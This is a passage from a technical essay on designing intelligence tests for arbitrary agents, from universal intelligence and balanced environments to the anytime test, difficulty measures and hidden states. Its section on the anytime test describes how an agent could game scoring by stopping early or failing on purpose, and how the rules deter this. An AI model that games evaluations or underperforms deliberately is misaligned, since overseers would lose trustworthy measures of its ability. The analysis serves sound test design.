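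Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue against requiring ergodicity. In many real environments some mistakes can't be undone, so a test without irreversible mistakes would misrepresent them. They also expect agents that can always recover to become greedier and less reflective, and they think environments that always allow recovery are easier to learn and succeed in. They offer no experimental evidence for this, but the reasoning is plausible. If the doors never locked, an agent could try both, and stopping to read a warning sign would save it only the few steps back from the wrong door.

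However, a locked door does not test caution if there is no warning sign and nothing the agent has seen before bears on the choice. Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes has the same defect when used as a single test item, since nothing in the first twelve rounds warns the player about the thirteenth.

An early mistake of this kind can hide an agent's ability for the rest of the session. Suppose the agent chooses a door and then has 100 steps with the lever behind it. An agent that pulls every time earns 100 behind the left door and 10 behind the right, while one that pulls or waits at random earns about 50 or 5. If both choose their doors by chance, the random agent goes left and the better agent goes right a quarter of the time. The random agent then earns about five times as much. Over ten such environments, the random agent earns more in total about 4% of the time. More environments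 would reduce the effect of luck further but would lengthen the test.

Theoretical results on learning also favour recoverable environments. Leike and Hutter note that near-optimal performance can be guaranteed in ergodic Markov decision processes, but not in all computable environments. The best substitute they list is weak asymptotic optimality, meaning that the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best still attainable shrinks to 0 on average over time. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp achieves this, but only by exploring so much that it takes actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

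An agent can also meet this criterion by walking into a trap. Once it is inside, the best attainable reward may be very low and easy to get, so the gap disappears. A tester who compared agents with the best result they could still achieve would make the same error, because an agent that chose the right door and pulled the poor lever at every step would look perfect.

Reward-sensitivity is a reasonable compromise, because it allows irreversible mistakes but requires that the agent's later actions still affect its rewards. It does not remove the luck in a blind first choice, but a tester could reduce that luck by putting irreversible choices only where the agent has already had a chance to learn their consequences.

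### Lost positions in draughts

Many ordinary board games are not reward-sensitive. In English draughts (checkers), there are positions where every move loses against a sufficiently good opponent. If a loss scores −1 and nothing else counts, every continuation from such a position has the same total reward, so the tester learns nothing from the remaining moves. A weaker opponent might let the player escape, in which case the choice of move still matters.

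Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest that the score also reflect the moves and positions before the loss, so that losing in 45 moves could count as better than losing in 25. For instance, if a loss scored −1 plus 0.01 for every move survived, the two losses would score −0.55 and −0.75, and a player in a hopeless position would still have a reason to prolong the game.

The new scoring slightly changes the game, so the number of points per move matters. If each move survived were worth a tenth of a point instead, a player who lost after 45 moves would get 3.5 points, more than the 1 point for a win, so the test would reward stalling.

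Playing a series of games would be another remedy. A lost position would then be a dead end only until the next game, so the series would be reward-sensitive for a large enough n. But the player would still have to finish each lost game, which could take up much of a short session.

### A limit on total reward

Rewards can depend on actions at every step and still be badly distributed over time. Legg and Hutter needed a rule for this distribution because the total reward in an endless interaction can be infinite. The usual solution is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward at step i by γⁱ for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten steps ahead and about 0.004 a hundred steps ahead. An agent with this discount rate has little reason to plan much more than about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead.

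Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting for a definition of intelligence because, whatever the discount rate, some task requires looking further ahead. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses, but not for chess. They also consider dividing the reward at step i by i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They instead limit each environment's total reward to 1, which they consider simpler. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and the definition needs no discount rate.

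Some critics objected that nothing in the real universe limits an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter answered that, strictly speaking, the limit belongs to a separate goal system, which their model merges with the environment for simplicity.

The limit causes more trouble in a practical test. After n steps the total reward is at most 1, so the average per step is at most 1/n, which is 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.001 after 1,000. Every agent's average goes to 0 as the session gets longer, so the tester cannot use averages to compare sessions of different lengths. Totals don't solve the problem either. Legg and Hutter's rewards are never negative, so even a random agent's total tends to grow with the session, and a higher total might reflect only a longer session rather than ability.

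Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also object that the limit makes agents hasty. Most of the reward usually comes in the first few steps, so agents have to collect it before it runs out. An environment can give its reward late, but its program must specify the delay. Waiting until step 1,000 might add 10 bits to the program, which would reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

How quickly an agent must learn to score well depends on how fast the rewards shrink. In the halving button game, a chimpanzee that needed 30 presses to learn the rule scored practically the same as one that never learned it. If each reward were 99% of the one before instead of half, the first 30 presses would make up only about 26% of the total reward, and the chimpanzee would score about 0.83, compared with 1/3 for one that never learned. But a chimpanzee that needed 1,000 presses would still score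 only about 1/3.

Reward-sensitivity helps a little here, since it excludes the environment that gives out its whole reward on the first action. It requires that some reward always remain for later choices to affect, but that reward can become negligible. The halving game is 1-action reward-sensitive, yet less than a thousandth of the total reward is left after ten presses.

Requiring a minimum difference in reward between courses of action would prevent this, but it is incompatible with the limit on total reward. If rewards were never negative and two courses of action always differed by at least 0.01, the better one would always earn at least 0.01. An agent that took the better course 101 times in a row would then exceed the maximum total of 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore drop the limit on the total and restrict the individual rewards instead.

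### Balanced environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an environment balanced if it meets two conditions:

- Every reward lies between −1 and 1.
- A random agent, which picks every action with equal probability, has an expected total reward of 0.

The second condition excludes benevolent environments, where random behaviour tends to earn a positive total, and hostile ones, where it tends to earn a negative total. The agent's total can now go above 1 or below −1, so the tester can divide it by the number of steps to get a meaningful average. A positive average means the agent did better than chance.

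An experimenter can give negative rewards without causing pain. An ape could get nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward between −1/3 and 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher. The experimenter could also take back a piece of fruit that the ape has already won.

In one example, a robot has three buttons and sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty. It gets +1 for pressing the button that matches the cell with the white ball, −1 for the cell with the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The experimenter can give these rewards as two bananas for +1, one for 0 and none for −1. At each step, the environment shows one of four arrangements with equal probability.

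| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| white, empty, black | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2 because the black ball is never in the first cell. A robot that always presses button 2 averages −1/4, as does one that always presses button 3. A random robot presses each button a third of the time and averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0, so the environment is balanced. A robot that follows the white ball averages 1.

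Each row of the table also adds up to 0, so a random robot's expected reward is 0 at every step. This is stricter than the definition, which concerns only the long-run total. An environment that gave every agent a reward of +1 at the first step, −1 at the second and 0 afterwards would satisfy the definition, but a tester who stopped after one step would think a random agent had done well. The stricter condition is therefore safer for a test that can end at any moment.

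An environment that always gives a reward of 0 is balanced but not discriminative, so the test needs both conditions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have designed an environment class that meets both and can still express any computation. More generally, they suggest proving that an environment is balanced, checking it by experiment, or using a reference machine that generates only balanced environments. In simple cases, a tester can adjust the rewards. The original button game becomes balanced if the reward is 1 for a correct press and −1/2 for a wrong one, because a random agent is right a third of the time, so its average reward is 0.

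The same adjustment can remove almost all the penalty for failure in a dangerous environment. For example, a mountain path might have ten forks, where one branch at each fork is safe and the other ends in a fall. An agent that chooses at random gets through once in 1,024 attempts on average. If success earns 1 and a fall loses 1, its expected reward is about −0.998. No reward can exceed 1, so the only way to balance the environment is to reduce the penalty for a fall to 1/1,023. An agent that falls every time then loses almost nothing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reject ergodicity because real mistakes can be final, but balance is also unrealistic, because acting at random in a dangerous place usually ends badly.

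### Treating reward and punishment alike

A random agent can also get a score of 0 without every environment being balanced, if the environments cancel out across the whole class. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, extend universal intelligence to environments with rewards between −1 and 1 and an expected total in the same range for every agent. They then pair each agent and each environment with an opposite, which they call its dual. The dual of an agent behaves as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign, so it seeks punishment as skilfully as the original seeks reward. The dual of an environment pays the opposite of each reward. If both change places with their duals, the expected total keeps its size and changes its sign:

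V(dual of π, dual of μ) = −V(π, μ).

If the reference machine is symmetric, meaning that the shortest program for every environment is as long as the shortest program for its dual, then each environment has the same weight as its dual. Alexander and Hutter prove that, in that case, the universal intelligence of an agent's dual is the negative of the agent's own. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, because changing their signs does not affect its behaviour. Its universal intelligence therefore equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

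The game with the white and black balls shows how the cancellation works. The dual environment rewards the black ball and punishes the white one. A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2 in the first environment and −1/2 in the second. A robot that always follows the white ball, whatever reward it gets, averages 1 and −1. Only a robot that uses the rewards to work out which ball to follow can do well in both. Symmetry is stricter than balance in one respect, because it gives a zero score to every agent that ignores rewards, not only the random one. It also lets individual environments be hostile, so the fall from the mountain path can keep its full penalty. But a tester with a small sample has to include both members of each pair for the scores to cancel.

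Alexander and Hutter show that symmetric machines exist by modifying an ordinary one. Every program on the new machine starts with an extra bit. If the bit is 0, the rest of the program runs as before, and if it is 1, the machine reverses the signs of all rewards. An environment and its dual then have programs of equal length. The method works on almost any machine, including rigged ones, so it does not solve the problem of choosing the machine. Hibbard's machine, for example, gives chess half the weight. The modified version would give about a quarter each to chess and to chess with the rewards reversed. An engine that plays to win regardless of rewards would gain nothing from the pair, but an agent that had mastered only these two games would still score far too high.

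*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any score that is a weighted sum of expected rewards, this symmetry between every agent and its dual holds exactly when every agent that is its own dual scores 0. The second condition looks weaker than the symmetry. It covers agents that ignore rewards and agents that react to the size of a reward but not to its sign.

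The proof combines an agent with its dual into a mixture that tosses a coin at the start and then behaves throughout as one or the other. This mixture is its own dual, so it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the other two scores, which must therefore be negatives of each other. Alexander and Hutter had already given this argument informally, but in the formal framework an agent is only a rule that gives probabilities for actions based on the history, so it has no private memory to store the result of the toss.

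Alexander and colleagues solve this by letting the mixture infer the result from its own past actions. For example, a half-and-half mixture of an agent that always presses L and one that always presses R is equally likely to press either button first. If it pressed L, only the first agent could have done so, and the mixture presses L from then on.

An agent that reliably collects punishments gets a negative score, but it may be as capable as one that reliably collects rewards, just as someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false test must know as much as someone who gets them all right. Alexander and Hutter suggest that the absolute value of the score could measure an agent's ability to push rewards to either extreme, while the ordinary score measures performance. They regard both measures as valid. The ordinary score is easier to justify for a tester who uses rewards in place of instructions,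 because it shows whether the agent did what the rewards encouraged.

Where zero falls on the reward scale can also affect behaviour. Alexander and Hutter compare a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollar with one that always pays between −1 and 0. The second is the first with a dollar subtracted from every payment, but a player who is free to leave should stay at the first and quit the second at once. Similarly, if an animal can walk away from a test, shifting all the rewards to balance the environment may change how long it takes part.

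### Equal weight and equal influence

Balance gives random behaviour the same average score in every environment, but the best possible average can still differ. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, the player guesses the number of heads in two fair tosses. A player who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time, just like a random agent in the button game, so both games are balanced if a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1/2. A perfect player of the button game averages 1, but nobody can be right more than half the time in the Two Coins Game, so the best possible average there is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

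Suppose a test consists of these two games with equal weights. If an agent masters the buttons but guesses the coins at random, it scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If it finds the best strategy for the coins but presses the buttons at random, it scores (0 + 1/4)/2 = 0.125. Mastering the buttons therefore adds four times as much to the score as playing the coins optimally, despite the equal weights.

Dividing each score by the best attainable one would correct this, giving both agents 0.5. The best attainable score is easy to calculate for two small games, but often impossible for the tester to calculate in a large environment class. The tester could divide by the best result so far instead, but then earlier agents' scores would change whenever a new agent did better, and the scale would no longer be absolute.

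Even a correct maximum would not guarantee that environments influence the agents' ranking equally. An environment where no agent in the comparison can do better than chance contributes nothing to the ranking, however high its maximum. An environment's influence depends on how far apart the agents' scores are, and therefore on which agents take the test.

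## Difficulty, response time and adapting the test

An environment can't separate two agents if it is so easy that both master it or so hard that both fail. To choose suitable environments in advance, a tester needs to know how difficult they are. An environment can be easy even if its shortest description is long, so the length of that description, which universal intelligence uses to weight environments, is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

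### Long descriptions of easy environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment whose first 1,000 steps follow no pattern and then repeat forever. Any program for this environment has to list all 1,000 steps, so the environment's Kolmogorov complexity K is high. An agent with a large memory can still do well by recording the first 1,000 steps and using that record from then on. A person without a notebook would struggle, so difficulty also depends on the agent.

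Another environment returns the same observation and reward whatever the agent does, except at steps whose number is a power of 2. There, the outcome depends on a complicated formula over the agent's previous actions. Only 10 of the first 1,000 steps are powers of 2, and only 20 of the first million, so the formula hardly affects an agent's average reward. (Strict reward-sensitivity would exclude this environment, because the stretches where actions have no effect keep getting longer.)

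In the remaining example, the agent has two actions, and nearly every sequence of actions leads to a very simple part of the environment, but one particular sequence of n actions leads to a complex part. An agent that acts at random finds that sequence with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for n = 20. Almost every agent therefore sees only the simple part. This can't happen with a string, because a reader sees all of it, whereas an agent usually explores only a small part of its environment.

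Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that many environments with long descriptions are easy, but that an environment with a short description always looks simple. The second claim seems too strong for agents with limited time. A good cipher with a 128-bit key needs only a short program, but an agent predicting its output might have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves remark that the rules of Go are much easier to learn than those of chess, and that learning a game's rules is different from playing it well.

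### Adding computation time

K also has two practical faults. Nobody can compute it, and an environment with a short program may take hours to respond to each action. For the first fault, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turn to a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm (to base 2) of the program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = the smallest l(p) + log time(p, x) such that U(p) = x.

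Time means the number of computation steps, so the speed of the hardware does not matter. Suppose a 12-bit program prints a string after 2³⁰ steps, and a 20-bit program prints it after 2¹⁰ steps. K depends only on length, so the 12-bit program ranks first. The totals for Kt are 12 + 30 = 42 and 20 + 10 = 30, so the 20-bit program ranks first under Kt.

Kt is computable because the search for the best program is finite. Once we have a program with a total of 30, any better one must be shorter than 30 bits and finish in fewer than 2³⁰ steps, so we can run every candidate up to that limit. With K, a shorter program that is still running might eventually print the string, and there is no general way to tell whether it will. The C-test grades its letter series by Kt. The series a, d, g, j, … has a value of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (where the answer is g) has a value of 12.

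An environment has no total running time, because the interaction can go on forever. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore use its slowest response within the first n steps, whatever the agent does:

Ktmax(μ, n) = the smallest l(p) + log(slowest response within n steps), over all programs p that describe μ.

If an environment's weight is 2^(−Ktmax), doubling its slowest response time halves its weight. An environment that can take an hour to respond has 3.6 billion times less weight than one with an equally long program that always responds within a microsecond, so a tester will almost never draw the slower one.

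The average response time is another option, but it may not converge over an endless interaction. The limit n is also necessary. For example, if the reward at step i depends on whether i is prime, checking this takes longer as i grows, so without a limit there would be no slowest response.

Ktmax therefore gives the tester a computable measure and environments that respond quickly. But it does not measure difficulty, since the environment with 1,000 patternless steps has a high Ktmax and the cipher has a low one.

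### More environments or longer sessions

A tester with limited time must also decide how many environments to use and how many steps to allow in each. If the tester never repeats an environment, a larger sample has to include more complex ones, which lowers the average reward. But allowing more steps raises the average reward by giving the agent more time to learn.

For example, suppose an agent needs 10 steps to learn an environment of complexity 1, 20 steps for complexity 2, and so on. It earns an average of 0 per step while learning and 1 per step afterwards. The test has one environment at each level of complexity.

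| Levels of complexity | Steps in each environment | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 10 | 1,000 | 0.945 |

All three rows describe the same agent, so the score means little without the other two columns. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered multiplying the reward by a correction that decreases with the number of steps and increases with complexity. They saw no easy way to determine this correction, because the right one differs between environments, and they expected people to argue permanently over any choice.

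Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want one automatic procedure that adapts to every agent by the same rule. A tester could instead give capable agents a few complex environments with long sessions and weak agents many simple ones with short sessions, but would then have to guess each agent's ability beforehand. The scores of agents that took different tests also could not be compared.

### Whether speed should count

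Legg and Hutter leave an agent's speed out of their definition of intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that a search through every possibility would then count as intelligent, even if it took years. But psychologists usually distinguish tests of speed from tests of what a person can solve at all, and they put intelligence tests in the second group, partly because many hard problems seem beyond a less able person even with unlimited time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe provide both timed and untimed tests.

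Timing each session lets an agent cheat. If the score is the average reward per action, an agent can act at random until its average is positive and then do nothing for the rest of the session. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by discarding the most recent rewards when an agent stops early. If the agent performed n actions and the last came at time t in a session of length τ, only the first n × t/τ rewards (rounded down) count. An agent that stayed active to the end would keep all its rewards, but one that took ten lucky actions in the first six seconds of a one-minute session and then stopped would keep only the first.

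### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test adjusts both complexity and time to the agent, and the tester can stop it at any moment. It works as follows:

1. The total score starts at 0, the complexity level at 1 and the session length at 1 microsecond. The list of used environments is empty.
2. The tester picks a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that is not on the list and whose complexity lies between the current level minus 1 and the current level. If there is none left, the level goes up by 1 and the tester looks again.
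3. The agent interacts with the environment until the session ends, and the tester adds its average reward to the total.
4. The level changes by level × reward/2, so it rises after a positive reward and falls after a negative one.
5. The session length grows by half, whatever the reward was.
6. The environment goes on the list, and the next round starts at step 2.
7. When the tester stops the test, the final score is the total divided by the number of environments used.

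Suppose the level has reached 4, and the next session lasts 2 seconds. The agent averages 0.5, so the level rises to 4 + 4 × 0.5/2 = 5, and the following session lasts 3 seconds. The agent then averages −0.4, so the level falls to 5 − 5 × 0.4/2 = 4, and the agent gets 4.5 seconds in a new environment. It cannot return to the earlier one and replay what it remembers.

Adaptive tests for people usually start at medium difficulty because the tester has some idea of what people can do. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe start at the lowest difficulty because an unknown agent might be a brilliant human or a very dull program, and might take microseconds or hours to act.

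The first 35 sessions each last less than a second and take about 3 seconds altogether. They still affect the score, because a person who needs a second to act gets 0 in all of them. After 50 sessions, or about 21 minutes, a person who earned the maximum reward in the other 15 would score 15/50 = 0.3, while an equally good program that could act within a microsecond would score 1.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to matter less as the test goes on, but its importance falls slowly. Each session takes up about a third of the total time so far, including the session itself, so doubling the length of the test adds fewer than two environments. The test can stop at any time, but extra time adds little precision. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe leave open how long it would take to assess a human or an ape reliably.

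In the version without a clock, each session lasts a set number of interaction steps, which grows in the same way (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, …). Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. An agent that does badly with the clock and well without it is probably capable but slow. But a slow agent can take a very long time to finish the version without a clock.

The rule for changing the level also has to deter agents from failing on purpose. If any negative reward sent an agent back to easier environments, it could alternate between rewards of 1 and −0.01 and average about 0.5 without ever facing a hard environment. Under the actual rule, a reward of 1 raises the level from 4 to 6, and a reward of −0.01 then lowers it only to 5.97. To return to level 4, the agent has to take a reward of −2/3, which brings its average over the two sessions down to 1/6.

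This greatly reduces the gain from deliberate failure but doesn't eliminate it. In a long test, an agent that fails deliberately and averages 1/6 might even outscore an honest agent that has reached environments where it does hardly better than chance. The ban on repeats limits this strategy, because the easy environments eventually run out.

### The effort of finding a solution

The anytime test still uses Ktmax to rank environments by difficulty. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) bases difficulty on the solution instead of the environment's description. It defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computation steps needed to find a good enough policy (a rule for choosing actions) and check that it works.

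The difficulty of a task depends on how good a result we require. In a test that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals, the subject sees two panels of dots and has to choose the one with fewer. Hernández-Orallo simulated a version with 1 to 16 dots of varying size on each panel. A program that counts the dots can be perfect, but he also tried one that instead picks random points on each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right about 87% of the time with 100 points per panel, 85% with 50, 75% with 10 and 57.5% with one.

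Many animal studies treat 80% as success, and 50 points are enough to meet that standard. A much stricter standard would require a different method, because a panel with fewer but larger dots can be darker. Hernández-Orallo therefore sets a tolerance ε. If results range from 0 to 1, a policy is acceptable when its expected result is at least 1 − ε.

He estimates the effort of finding such a policy using Levin's search procedure, which runs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, where L is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs therefore get more time, and each program's time doubles from one phase to the next. There are roughly 2^L programs to try before one of length L, so if the right program needs S steps, the search takes about 2^L × S steps. The logarithm of this is L + log S, the same sum as in Kt, applied here to the policy.

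If the task involves chance, one good result proves little, and the search has to repeat the trial. With B as the number of trials needed for a chosen level of confidence, the difficulty is

the smallest L + log S + log B, over all acceptable policies.

B is larger when results vary more and when the policy's average is closer to the threshold. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, the policy is 10 bits long and takes 200 steps, and the threshold is 0.5. If the policy always scores 1, four trials are enough for 95% confidence, and the difficulty is 10 + log(200 × 4) = 19.6. If it always scores 0.51, it takes 93 trials to be sure, and the difficulty is 24.2. (Two invented results, 0 and 1, start off every calculation, so that a few identical results do not look like certainty.)

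This definition gives sensible results for the environments where K was misleading. An environment that repeats 1,000 patternless steps has a long description but low difficulty, because a short policy can record the steps and reuse them. If only powers of 2 matter, a small tolerance lets the agent ignore them. A complex part that the agent can reach only by taking 20 particular actions adds no difficulty if the agent can do well enough elsewhere. If it can't, and it gets no clues to the right actions along the way, the policy has to specify all 20, which adds about 20 bits. The cipher is also hard by this definition, because a policy that predicts it must either contain the key or search for it.

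The definition still gives some odd results. Hernández-Orallo describes a task whose reward is 0 or 0.6 at random, whatever the agent does, with a threshold of 0.29999999. Every policy averages 0.3 and is acceptable, so the agent has nothing to find. But confirming this narrow margin with 95% confidence would take more than 10¹⁵ trials, which adds about 52 to the difficulty. Policy length also depends on the reference machine, and a policy that is short in a programming language may not be easy for a dolphin to acquire. The greatest obstacle is that the tester has to know the best policy before calculating the difficulty, so the definition is least practical for the hardest tasks.

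An adaptive test within a single task, such as division, also needs a difficulty for each question. The questions 6/3 and 1252/626 have the same answer, and if either were the whole task, the best policy would be to say "2". Hernández-Orallo concludes that a question is hard or easy only in relation to its task. He imagines listing the policy that requires the least effort for the whole task at each level of error tolerance, from lax to strict. A question's difficulty is the effort required by the first policy on the list that answers it correctly. In a test of letter series, a crude program that knows only a few common patterns could continue aaaaaaa, but continuing aacaeag would take a program that requires more effort.

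### Difficulty from other people's results

Psychologists normally estimate difficulty from the results of earlier test-takers. The standard method is item response theory, which gives each question (or item) a curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In its simplest form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Statistical software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered what. An adaptive test can then choose the items that reveal most about the person taking it.

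This method does not require anyone to know the best policy or its length, and it works for items that nobody can describe formally. But the difficulties it estimates are specific to the population that supplied the results. People find it harder to multiply two twenty-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a crowd, but the multiplication would be easier for a pocket calculator. Estimates from a mixed group would depend on how many people and how many calculators it contained, and might fit neither. A test for arbitrary agents has no natural population, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want to determine difficulty from theory.

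Both approaches produce similar graphs. In item response theory, each item has a curve, with ability on the horizontal axis. Hernández-Orallo instead draws a curve for each agent, with difficulty on the horizontal axis and the proportion of tasks the agent solves on the vertical. If the curve stays high and then drops, the difficulty at which it drops shows how far the agent's ability extends, which can't be seen from a single average.

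### Scales of demand

More recently, researchers working on language models have sought a practical method that does not depend on a population. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate each item by what it demands of whoever attempts it. Of their 18 rubrics, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, 5 cover areas of knowledge, and 2 cover other features that make an item harder. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. For example, a story in which a child looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

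A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues report that its ratings agreed well with human ones. They then tested 15 language models, all since superseded, and worked out each one's ability on every scale. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Predictions from these ratings were more accurate than those of rival methods, especially on tasks and benchmarks new to the predictor.

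The scales also separate demanding items from long ones. Suppose an exercise consists of ten simple additions and all ten must be right. A system that gets each addition right 95% of the time passes only about 60% of the time. Item response theory would rate the exercise as harder than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Zhou and colleagues give both the same rating for quantitative reasoning and record length on a separate scale. They warn that test designers often make benchmarks harder by lengthening items, and so underestimate what systems can do.

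These ratings do not depend on which systems take the test, and they are far easier to obtain than the shortest acceptable policy. But they are less general than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted. The rubrics divide ability into categories that make sense to people, and Zhou and colleagues chose those categories to suit language models, leaving out auditory processing, for example. It is unclear how to use the rubrics to rate a maze for a rat.

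*Scales++* (2025) uses the same ratings to shorten a test by selecting a small subset of a benchmark's items. Its 16 scales cover the abilities and areas of knowledge a task requires but not the task's length, so they may not distinguish a task with one addition from a task with ten.

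## Hidden states, locality and regular structure

Two environments can offer the same rewards and be equally hard, yet make different demands on an agent. In one, the agent can see everything that matters, while in the other it has to remember something it can no longer see, or work out a rule in one place and apply it elsewhere. These demands depend on which parts of the environment's state the agent can observe and which parts affect each other.

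### A lever and a door

Suppose an agent faces a lever and a closed door. At each step it can pull the lever or push the door. The door opens only if the agent has pulled the lever an odd number of times since the door last opened. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. The lever springs back after each pull and the door swings shut after it opens, so the agent sees the same thing at every step.

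A push opens the door after one pull but not after two, even though the agent's last action (a pull), last reward (0) and view are the same in both cases. Looking further back does not always help. The last ten steps are identical after ten pulls and after eleven, but a push opens the door after eleven and not after ten. The same happens with any fixed number of steps, so the environment is not an nth-order Markov decision process for any n. However, its hidden state is a single bit (whether the number of pulls is odd), so an agent can track it with one bit of memory.

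An agent that keeps this bit can alternate between pulling and pushing, which earns 0.5 per step. An agent without memory has to push with the same probability at every step, because it always sees the same thing. The best such probability is about 0.59, which earns 0.172 per step, hardly more than the 0.167 a random agent earns. If the tester also deducts 1/2 for every push against a locked door, the agent with one bit of memory still averages 0.5 per step in the long run, while the best agent without memory averages less than 0.04 and the random agent averages 0.

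One bit is no longer enough if the environment involves chance. Suppose each pull has a one in ten chance of slipping and not counting. The count is then odd with probability 0.9 after one pull and 0.18 after two. The best an agent can do is keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible hidden state given its past actions and observations. If a push fails, the agent can set the probability of an odd count to 0 and start again from there.

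If nothing is hidden, the agent needs none of this. A lamp that lights up whenever the count is odd would reduce the game to two rules: pull if the lamp is off, and push if it is on. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of environments for programs that learn from rewards, makes the same point about chess and Go, where the best move depends only on the current position. An agent still needs memory to learn the rules of such an environment, but not to keep track of its state. An agent that forgets the state of anything it can no longer see could therefore get a top score on a test with only fully observable environments.

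### Traces the agent can reach

A hidden state tests memory and inference only if the agent can find out about it. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before the session to decide which of two buttons will earn a reward at step 100. Nothing else depends on the toss, and no other action earns anything. The agent's entire reward then depends on a result it can only guess. A hidden state that never affects any observation or reward is harmless, because the environment would be the same without it.

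This suggests a condition on hidden states: they must leave traces that the agent can reach within the test. More precisely, if two hidden states s and t call for different actions, there should be a sequence of actions a₁…aₘ, with m no greater than some limit k, such that

P(observations and rewards | s, a₁…aₘ) ≠ P(observations and rewards | t, a₁…aₘ).

The limit k must be much smaller than the number of steps in a session, so that the agent has time to use what it learns. In the lever game, k is 1 because one push shows whether the count was odd. In the coin example, the only trace appears at step 100, together with the only reward.

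The agent must also have a fair chance of finding the right sequence. If only one particular sequence of 20 actions reveals the state, the state is as hard to reach as the complex part in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example. Even easy access to the state is not always enough. When the experimenter hides the ball in the button game and moves it according to a patternless list, every press reveals something about where the ball was but nothing about where it will be next.

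In *Towards Flexible Task Environments for Comprehensive Evaluation of Artificial Intelligent Systems* (2015), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues note that tasks suited to human-level intelligence often contain hidden variables that an agent can infer only from other, partly correlated ones. For instance, a baker cannot see the inside of a loaf but can judge it from the colour of the crust and the time in the oven.

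*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of environments that makes access to hidden information an explicit setting. The generator starts with a mathematical problem, such as how much stock a shop should order in each period, chooses its numbers at random and solves it. A language model then turns the problem into a set of software tools, with a scenario based on real documents. In the stock problem, the agent sees its current stock, the prices and a forecast, but not the table of actual demand.

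Some environments also offer probes, which are actions that show the agent something hidden without changing the state. Probes and decisions use the same limited number of turns, so the agent must weigh finding out more against acting on what it knows. The designer decides what the agent sees at the start, what it can discover and what stays hidden.

Shen and colleagues score an agent on a scale where 0 is what a fixed default policy earns and 1 is the most an agent could earn if it knew all the numbers. If the default earns 40 and the maximum is 100, an agent that earns 85 scores 0.75. They know the maximum, which testers usually don't, because they solve the problem before building the environment. But an agent that has to discover the numbers may be unable to reach the maximum, so 0.75 could be close to the best it can do in one environment and mediocre in another. Any result below the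 default also scores 0, so the scale doesn't distinguish poor agents from disastrous ones.

Shen and colleagues generated 3,300 environments for a few cents each, and compared problems written out in full with interactive versions that revealed or hid the numbers. Language models did well on the written problems but much worse on the interactive versions. The researchers conclude that most of the gap that training can close comes from having to act in a changing state, not from the underlying mathematics. After training on three families of problems, one model's mean score across five families rose from 0.204 to 0.815. The model also improved on eight families it had not trained on and on outside benchmarks, including a simulated year of running an online shop. This suggests that the skill is fairly general, although the method only covers problems that someone already knows how to solve.

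### What local rules save

An environment's dynamics are local if each part is affected only by nearby parts. Observation and action are local if the agent sees and changes only its surroundings. An environment can have either kind of locality without the other. A row of falling dominoes has local dynamics, because each domino knocks over only its neighbour, but someone watching can see the whole row. Conversely, someone in a closed room observes only the room, but the dynamics are not local if the switch on the wall controls a lamp in another building.

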